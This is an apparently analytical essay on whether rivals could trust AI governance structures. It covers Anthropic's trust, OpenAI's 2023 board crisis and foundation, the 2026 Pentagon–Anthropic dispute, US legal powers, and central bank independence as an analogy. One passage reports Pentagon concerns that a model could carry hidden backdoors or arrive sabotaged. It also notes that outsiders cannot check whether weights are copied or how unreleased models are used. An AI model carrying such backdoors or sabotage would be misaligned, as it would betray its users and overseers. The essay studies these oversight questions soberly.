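The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power that Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe for investors.

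The majority needed for this grew over time because the designers thought commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful, a concern similar to the power shift problem. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page fact-checked by an AI model, gives the threshold as 85 per cent of voting power from November 2025. Shareholders with just over 15 per cent of the votes could then have saved the trust.

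loops found no such override in the company's September 2026 charter. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of shareholders. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and noticed references to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

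*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that after the share sale the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits other reports about Class E. Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections, and a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), describes it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

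Mowshowitz's list of takeaways omits the size of the vote required, so a rival would need to get that figure from the charter and the trust agreement. If the old 85 per cent threshold still applied to general votes, the founders would need 34.9 points on top of their 50.1, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. If majorities of the founders' and employees' stock were enough, the seven founders would need to win over only their own staff.

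Anthropic also has a plan in case the Class T share disappears or someone who does not share the company's mission gets hold of it. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That flexibility is reasonable for what the trust's designers called a modest experiment, but it is a problem for rivals because none of the reported ways to amend the trust requires the consent of a competitor or a foreign state.

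*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would see at once that the trust had no real power. That now seems too pessimistic, since the trust has appointed several directors since then. The post also warned, more plausibly, that trustees have to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that an agreement could easily leave them too weak to do so even if nobody intended that. It cited OpenAI as a case where actual power did not match the formal documents.

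### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a charity whose board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The board had six members, three of whom worked for the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by a simple majority.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The directors had the legal authority to make both removals.

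The directors lost control of the company over the weekend. Investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many signatories expected to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

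An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. The board never tried to stop a dangerous model, and it explained itself badly. A board with good evidence of danger to show its staff might have kept more of them on its side.

However, the board lost for a reason that would apply in other cases. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make 700 people work for his successor. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and plenty of computing power, so the staff could have continued similar work there. South Africa stayed in Namibia after its removal as trustee for much the same reason.

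The keeping condition needs an extra term to allow for this. Let *s* be the chance that a penalty, once imposed, stays in force. A custodian then keeps its word if

*chance of detection × s × penalty ≥ gain from breach*

In the first worked example, the expected penalty of 30 outweighed the gain of 20. If the custodian thinks its staff and investors have an even chance of reversing the penalty, the expected penalty falls to 15 and the custodian gains by breaching. *s* probably falls as the system improves, because investors have more to lose from a stoppage and staff shares are worth more.

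A coalition of OpenAI's chief executive, employees and outside investors defeated its board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave. That may be more orderly, but it makes the trust weaker than it looks. If the founders need the employees' votes, however, employees who care about the mission can protect the trust by refusing to vote with them, and Anthropic has hired many such people. A rival would have to guess how they would vote when their own jobs and savings depended on the outcome.

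### The foundation and its power to halt a release

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation and the OpenAI Foundation received 26 per cent of the equity. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the company. This gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors.

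The memorandum also confirms the powers of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release seems much easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because the staff keep their jobs and their boss and have little reason to resign in the hundreds over a delay of a few weeks.

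But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in.

The power to halt releases also doesn't address much of what a rival fears. A company with a far better model might gain most by keeping it private and using it for its own research, perhaps to build an even better one, and then there would be no release to halt. To reassure rivals, a committee would need an equally explicit power over internal use.

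Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly giving out grants. She worries most that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". When the foundation considers whether to overrule the company, many of its directors are reviewing decisions they helped make.

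OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The foundation therefore has at least two directors with no vote on the company's commercial plans, though they do not have a majority on its board.

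The 26 per cent stake creates another conflict. If halting a release cut the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would lose $26 billion, leaving it less to spend on charity. Anthropic's trustees face no such loss, because the Class T share has no economic rights. The foundation's directors would not make the personal profit that *Keech* forbids, because the shares belong to the charity. But a director who believes the charity will do a great deal of good with the money has an honest reason not to halt the release.

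OpenAI may also try to renegotiate its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company did so because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI and the attorneys general could agree to such a change without asking any rival.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic has withdrawn a promise that rivals might have relied on. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay releases if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

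Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will pace its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

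To critics, this confirmed their suspicions about the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than formal guardrails do, and that its trust and board are weak and opaque. The trust did not prevent the change. Its appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February, and the trustees may have agreed with the change anyway.

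Anthropic argues, with some merit, that the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and several careless ones continue. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable because it covered exactly this situation. In the terms North borrows from Shepsle, the promise was credible only in the motivational sense, so nothing else bound Anthropic to it when the motive weakened. OpenAI is more candid about this in its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

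A rival might reasonably prefer a pledge to pause if others also pause. Such a pledge gives each developer a reason to comply, because its own breach would release the others. But developers would need some way to check who has paused, and neither company's trustees can provide that for the other company.

### What a rival could check and enforce

A competitor or foreign state can find out a good deal about both structures, including the names of the directors and trustees and the terms of the public memorandum with California. Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable than a press release, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

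On 22 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had still not disclosed the trust's terms. loops had called on the company to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and thought the share sale might make them public. US securities rules require a company going public to file its charter and many of its important contracts. A rival's lawyers should insist on reading the trust agreement, particularly the clauses on amendment and on removing trustees, before they give the trust any weight.

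What happens inside the company is much harder to check. Aprill says it is really hard to know how well these companies are governed, because the law requires them to disclose little. An outsider can't see whether someone has copied the weights or which staff may run an unreleased model. According to *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, Anthropic's trustees can request an external review of the company's risk reports. This review and the embedded evaluators are the closest either structure comes to an inspection. A rival would gain much more from them if it could help choose the reviewers and receive their findings directly.

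Employees who speak out are another source of information. The effective altruism post accuses Anthropic of using concealed non-disparagement clauses, which forbade some departing staff to criticise it, and of backing down only after OpenAI was publicly criticised for a similar practice. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in 2024 that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Any custody agreement ought to ban these clauses, because they can stop employees from disclosing breaches that a rival would need to act on.

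Enforcement is weaker still. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust can be enforced only by the company and by groups of shareholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. The trust exists to restrain these same parties. If the trustees neglected their duties in a way that suited the company and its investors, nobody with a right to sue would have much reason to do so. The League's mandates had a similar flaw, since South Africa had a vote in the body that supervised it.

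A rival could try to become a shareholder, but at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, even 1 per cent of Anthropic would cost $15 billion. Once a public benefit corporation is listed, Delaware allows shareholders with a holding worth just $2 million to sue over whether its directors have balanced the interests they are supposed to balance. But the courts will accept almost any decision by directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve of it. Such a lawsuit might therefore embarrass the company, but it would rarely block a decision.

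It is also unclear what a rival would accuse the directors of. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails. A trustee who believes that humanity is safest if Anthropic closes the loop first would be doing their duty by helping it win. The trust could work as its designers intended and still let Anthropic keep sole use of its models, which is what rivals fear. To reassure rivals, trustees would need a narrower instruction, such as to refuse any transfer or internal use of a model unless an agreed list permits it.

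OpenAI's arrangement has a better enforcer in California's attorney general, who has lawyers and investigators, can take the foundation to court, and does not depend on OpenAI's profits. A competing American company could send the attorney general evidence of a breach and hope for a response, though it would have no right to one. A foreign government could send the same evidence, but it would be asking an elected American official to restrain an American company for another state's benefit.

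## When the host government wants the system: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company's trustees and directors can do little against a demand from its own government. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

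### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By July 2025, after 18 months of vetting, Anthropic had clearance for Top Secret work. It also had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself.

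That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were arguing over who would decide how Claude could be used, rather than over any planned operation.

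On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

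The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

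### The copy that Anthropic could not reach

Once Anthropic had supplied finished models to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see what anyone asked them, alter them or shut them down. The two limits on use existed only in a contract. The chance of detection in the keeping condition was close to zero. If an office in the Pentagon had quietly used Claude to sift Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower.

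The Pentagon objected to what Anthropic could do before delivery. Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors. He also initially told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. The two sides distrusted each other for similar reasons, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and the Pentagon could not fully inspect how Anthropic had trained it.

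### Two statutes and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that have different routes for legal challenge. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and the supplier can challenge that in an ordinary federal court. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives a similar power to the secretary and the heads of other agencies, but only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use.

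Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that Anthropic did not fit the description in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to ban military contractors from all dealings with the company.

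The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the other designation because the risk of financial harm to one company weighed less than the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies on a broader definition, since section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". The majority gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

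The evidence about that operation was thin. In a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's role, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

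On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, with the section 4713 designation in force and the section 3252 designation set aside.

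A foreign rival could take some comfort that an American judge restrained the president's agencies within four weeks. But Judge Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to speak and to do business, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Neither court had to decide whether the government could force Anthropic to hand over a model or drop its limits, because Hegseth never carried out that threat.

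### What American law lets the government take

The government has at least five kinds of legal power over an AI company, and most of them do not touch the weights.

| Power | What it reaches | Payment | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Use of the model, and possibly a copy of the weights | The price of the order | Available, but wilful refusal is a crime |
| Procurement exclusion | The company's business | None | Depends on the statute |
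| Export controls | Transfers of weights or chips to foreigners | None | Very limited |
| Emergency economic powers | Property and dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Usually none | Available, but deferential |
| Part ownership | The company's decisions | The price of the stake | Company and contract law |

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. It is less clear that he can dictate what the company sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold a version of Claude retrained to refuse nothing. The rules also exempt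 some items that a company makes only for its own use, which might cover an unreleased model.

A rival should not rely much on these exceptions, because the executive branch wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Congress could also restore the president's power to requisition property, which was in the original Act but which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953. The Act can also help the government find a model. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report who possessed the weights of their most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in 2025.

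Exclusion from procurement takes only customers from the company, but losing them can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The Justice Department later read the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the department told the court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work.

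Export controls matter most for a plan to place a model with a custodian abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but dropped it in May before companies had to comply. A similar rule could stop an American company from sending weights to a neutral country. It could also stop the company from showing them to a foreign inspector in California, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily face.

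The president has no general emergency power to seize a company. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. If the custodian is in the United States, giving a rival state a formal share in the AI system so that it has a right to sue may also give the president power to freeze the system.

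The government can also gain influence by taking shares in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants, most of which it had already awarded, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It had earlier acquired a "golden share" in US Steel, a single share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then suggested that the government might take stakes in defence contractors. An Intel-style stake in an AI company would bring money and some influence but no access to the weights. A golden share might also let the government veto a transfer of the weights to an international custodian. It would be like Anthropic's Class T share with the government as trustee.

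If the government did take a model, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation. That would protect the company's shareholders but not the rival, which would then face a state with sole use of the model.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The accusation has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can replace a president and Congress can change the laws of war, but no citizen can vote out Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates dangerous uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned for permission,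 which would be a poor arrangement during a missile attack.

Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a specific operation. Anthropic had sold a product on stated terms and offered to help the customer leave. Limiting a system to "lawful" use also constrains the buyer less when the buyer writes some of the rules. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, for example, is a directive it can revise.

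The government seems right that a supplier should not approve operations one by one. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, but it is not much of a reason to punish the supplier. The argument for compulsion would be stronger if Anthropic had the only model that could do the job, because its refusal would deny the country a capability that elected leaders had decided they needed. A custodian of the world's most capable system would be in that position.

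Agencies' response to Mythos, Anthropic's next model, suggests that the desire for a better system can quickly outweigh a dispute with its developer. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by around April, weeks after the president told every agency to stop using the company's products.

Neither side was arguing on a foreign rival's behalf, so Anthropic's stand would have given even a Chinese official who admired it little reason to feel safer. The company's limit on surveillance protected Americans, and its policy already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

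### An accord that binds one side, loosely

Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

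On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

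These duties fall on the companies. Trump also signed the accord, but the companies' promise to hire auditors does not oblige the Pentagon to respect a usage policy, and a voluntary document does not limit the powers Congress has given the president. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force. Even if it did, the framework would restrain federal agencies only if the law expressly covered them.

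The auditors could still be useful to a rival, since outsiders would be examining the company's models and controls. But each company hires its own auditor, and the Director of National Intelligence, whom a foreign government would hardly consider neutral, chairs the task force. The auditors would also struggle to check military use, because if Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, an auditor with access only to Anthropic's records cannot either. For the accord to reassure a rival, the government would have to promise something in return, such as demanding a model only by written order and letting the auditor disclose that the order exists.

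### What a rival should infer

Anthropic kept two limits when doing so put billions of dollars at risk, so it was probably sincere about them. Its conduct is stronger evidence than any mission statement, though its abandoned promise to pause training suggests that its firmness varies with the subject.

It is poor evidence about whether the United States will refrain from misusing AI. The Pentagon had another supplier the same day, and the president kept powers that he had not yet used. A rival has to consider two ways for custody to fail, and they combine. With invented figures, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the company breaks its word and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that its government compels it to. The chance of a breach is then

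1 − (0.98 × 0.80) = 21.6 per cent.

Perfect trustees, incorruptible staff and flawless internal audits would reduce the risk only to 20 per cent. The rival in the first worked example would accept no more than 10 per cent, so it would refuse custody however much it trusted the company.

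## The Federal Reserve and the independence of central banks

Governments sometimes give up a power that they expect to misuse, and the best-studied example is the power to create money. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates instead of the president, and the law restricts the president's power to dismiss the people who run it. Most rich countries have a similar arrangement. Many central banks also store foreign governments' gold, but their independence matters here because it is a host state's attempt to limit its own power.

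### Why a promise of low inflation fails

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency, in which the best plan today stops being the best plan once others have acted on it. In their simplest example, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will build no flood defences there. But people can foresee that if they build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them, so they build.

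Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and output y rises above its normal level y*:

y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

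where *a* measures how strongly output responds to the surprise. The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants output to be higher than normal by an amount *k*, perhaps because an election is near. It tries to minimise the loss

½π² + ½λ(y − y* − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Substituting the first equation into the second, and choosing π while taking expectations as given, yields the condition

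π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

The public knows what the government wants and can do the same calculation, so it expects the inflation it will get. Setting πᵉ equal to π leaves

π = λak

Economists call this the inflation bias. Output stays at y* because everyone expects the inflation, so the government suffers it and gains nothing.

Let *a* = 1, *k* = 4 and λ = 0.5, with inflation and output in per cent. Inflation is then 2 per cent and the government's loss is 6. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be 4. But if the public believed a promise of zero, the government would minimise its loss, at about 2.7, by breaking the promise and choosing inflation of about 1.3 per cent. A government that kept its promise would still suffer if the public expected 2 per cent inflation, because output would fall to 2 per cent below normal and the loss would be 9.

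Barro and Gordon also considered reputation. Suppose that after a government breaks its promise, everyone expects 2 per cent inflation for a year. The government gains 1.3 this year by cheating and loses 2 next year, so it keeps its word only if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this one, which a president five months from an election may not do.

Alan Blinder, who was the Federal Reserve's vice-chairman in the mid-1990s, objected that he had never seen central bankers tempted in this way. In his account, they did not aim for output above normal, so *k* was zero and the bias disappeared. He may well be right about central bankers, but politicians can be tempted. President Nixon's tapes recorded him pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. If the temptation mostly affects politicians, that is a reason to keep them away from the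 decision.

### Appointing someone who minds inflation more

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments hand monetary policy to a central banker who cares less about output than they do. If the banker's weight on output is λ_b, the inflation bias becomes λ_b·ak. A banker with a weight of 0.1 would cut the bias from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

The drawback appears when an unexpected event, such as an oil shortage or a good harvest, changes output after people have agreed on wages but before the banker acts. A banker who cares about output will accept some extra inflation to soften a recession, and a stricter one will accept less. In the table, each year brings a shock of +3 or −3 per cent with equal probability, and the average loss is calculated using society's own weight of 0.5.

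| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | −2.0% | 7.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | −2.7% | 5.98 |
| 0 | 0% | −3.0% | 6.25 |

Society does best with a central banker who is stricter about inflation than society is but still cares about output. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann added an override, which lets the government overrule the banker in an extreme case if it accepts a penalty for doing so. British law has such an override. The Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but Parliament has to approve them within 28 days.

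Lawsuits and sanctions are meant to increase the penalty for breach. Rogoff's banker satisfies the keeping condition in another way, by valuing the gains from breach less. The same idea applies to Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares in the company, and would apply to an AI custodian with no army and no AI industry of its own. But a very cautious custodian might refuse to use the system in an emergency that both rivals thought justified it.

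In 1995, Bennett McCallum pointed out the main weakness of delegating interest rates to a strict central banker. A government that can appoint such a banker can usually dismiss one, so delegation doesn't solve the commitment problem. The public must still trust the government not to dismiss the banker when it wants different interest rates.

### The legal parts of independence

Lawmakers have tried to make the second promise harder to break. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) sets out most of the Federal Reserve's protections.

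| Protection | At the Federal Reserve | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Seven governors serve 14 years each, and a term ends every two years | Replacing the majority within one presidency |
| Removal only for cause | The president needs a substantial reason and must hear the governor's answer | Dismissing a governor over interest rates |
| Own budget | The Fed lives off its own income, with no annual vote in Congress | Starving it of money |
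| Narrow mandate | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Using money creation for other purposes |
| Published decisions | A statement follows each meeting, and minutes follow three weeks later | Doing the government a quiet favour |

Governors' 14-year terms protect the Federal Reserve's independence less than they appear to, because few governors serve a full term and each early departure gives the president another seat to fill. But the president does not choose everyone who votes on interest rates, because the committee that sets them also includes heads of the regional reserve banks, which commercial banks own.

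Congress could repeal all of this by ordinary statute, and neither of the country's earlier central banks survived. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, then easily won re-election. In the Court's account, the Second Bank's independence led to its end, because Jackson objected to a bank he could not control.

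The European Central Bank's independence is harder to revoke, because it is protected by a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. The EU's Court of Justice can also protect the national governors who sit on the bank's council. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the country's central bank governor from office during a bribery investigation. The court annulled the order the next year because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of misconduct, and Latvia complied. A custodian of AI would benefit from a similar rule, under which its host state had to prove misconduct to a court that the state did not appoint.

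### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in 1993. They scored the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth, unemployment or the size of economic swings, although Rogoff had predicted that it would make the swings larger.

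Sixteen countries are a small sample, and the pattern was less regular elsewhere. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti studied 72 countries in 1992 and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better guide to inflation. Argentina's central bank governors had lasted about 13 months on average since 1950, regardless of the term set by law.

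Adam Posen raised the more basic objection that countries whose citizens or banks hate inflation may both choose independent central banks and support the painful policies that keep inflation low. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have had stable prices under almost any law. In 1997 Campillo and Miron looked at about sixty countries and found that independence explained very little of the difference in inflation once they allowed for other influences, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

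Sudden changes in the law help separate these explanations. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The inflation rate implied by the prices of long-term British government bonds fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks. Public attitudes to inflation had not suddenly changed, and investors had long expected Labour to win, so the reform probably explains most of the fall.

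In 2008, Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson compared countries before and after they made their central banks more independent. Inflation fell most where the law placed moderate constraints on politicians. Countries with strong constraints had less of a problem to fix. Where constraints were weak, governments ignored the reform, as Zimbabwe's did before its hyperinflation.

Carola Binder collected reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about a tenth were under pressure from politicians at any given time, nearly always to cut interest rates. Legal independence did not prevent this, and inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure. In 2024 Thomas Drechsel counted the personal contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, including 160 under Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. He used the Nixon episode to distinguish pressure from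 ordinary business, so his results depend heavily on one president and one chairman. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise American prices by more than 8 per cent.

Together, the studies suggest that legal independence lowers inflation somewhat if the government already tends to obey the courts. This offers little reassurance to a rival, who needs protection most when the host state is tempted to disobey them.

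### Argentina and Turkey

In December 2009 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, ordered the central bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its reserves to pay government debt. The governor, Martín Redrado, stalled. She dismissed him by decree on 7 January 2010, although the bank's charter required her to consult a congressional committee first. A judge reinstated him the next day and froze the transfer.

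Redrado went back to work, but an appeal left his position uncertain, and police stopped him from entering the building on 24 January. He resigned five days later. His successor cooperated, and the government used new decrees to take the reserves. The protections had delayed the president by about two months. In 2012 Congress widened the bank's mandate and let it lend the government more.

Argentina's government also corrupted the inflation figures that would have exposed the damage. It replaced senior staff at the national statistics office in 2007. By 2010 official inflation was about 11 per cent, while private economists estimated it at around 25 per cent. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data.

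Turkey's failure took longer and was easier to see. A 2001 law had made the central bank independent and made price stability its main aim. In 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint and dismiss governors by decree. He replaced the governor four times between July 2019 and June 2023. He dismissed one of them, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, after about four months in office and two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened.

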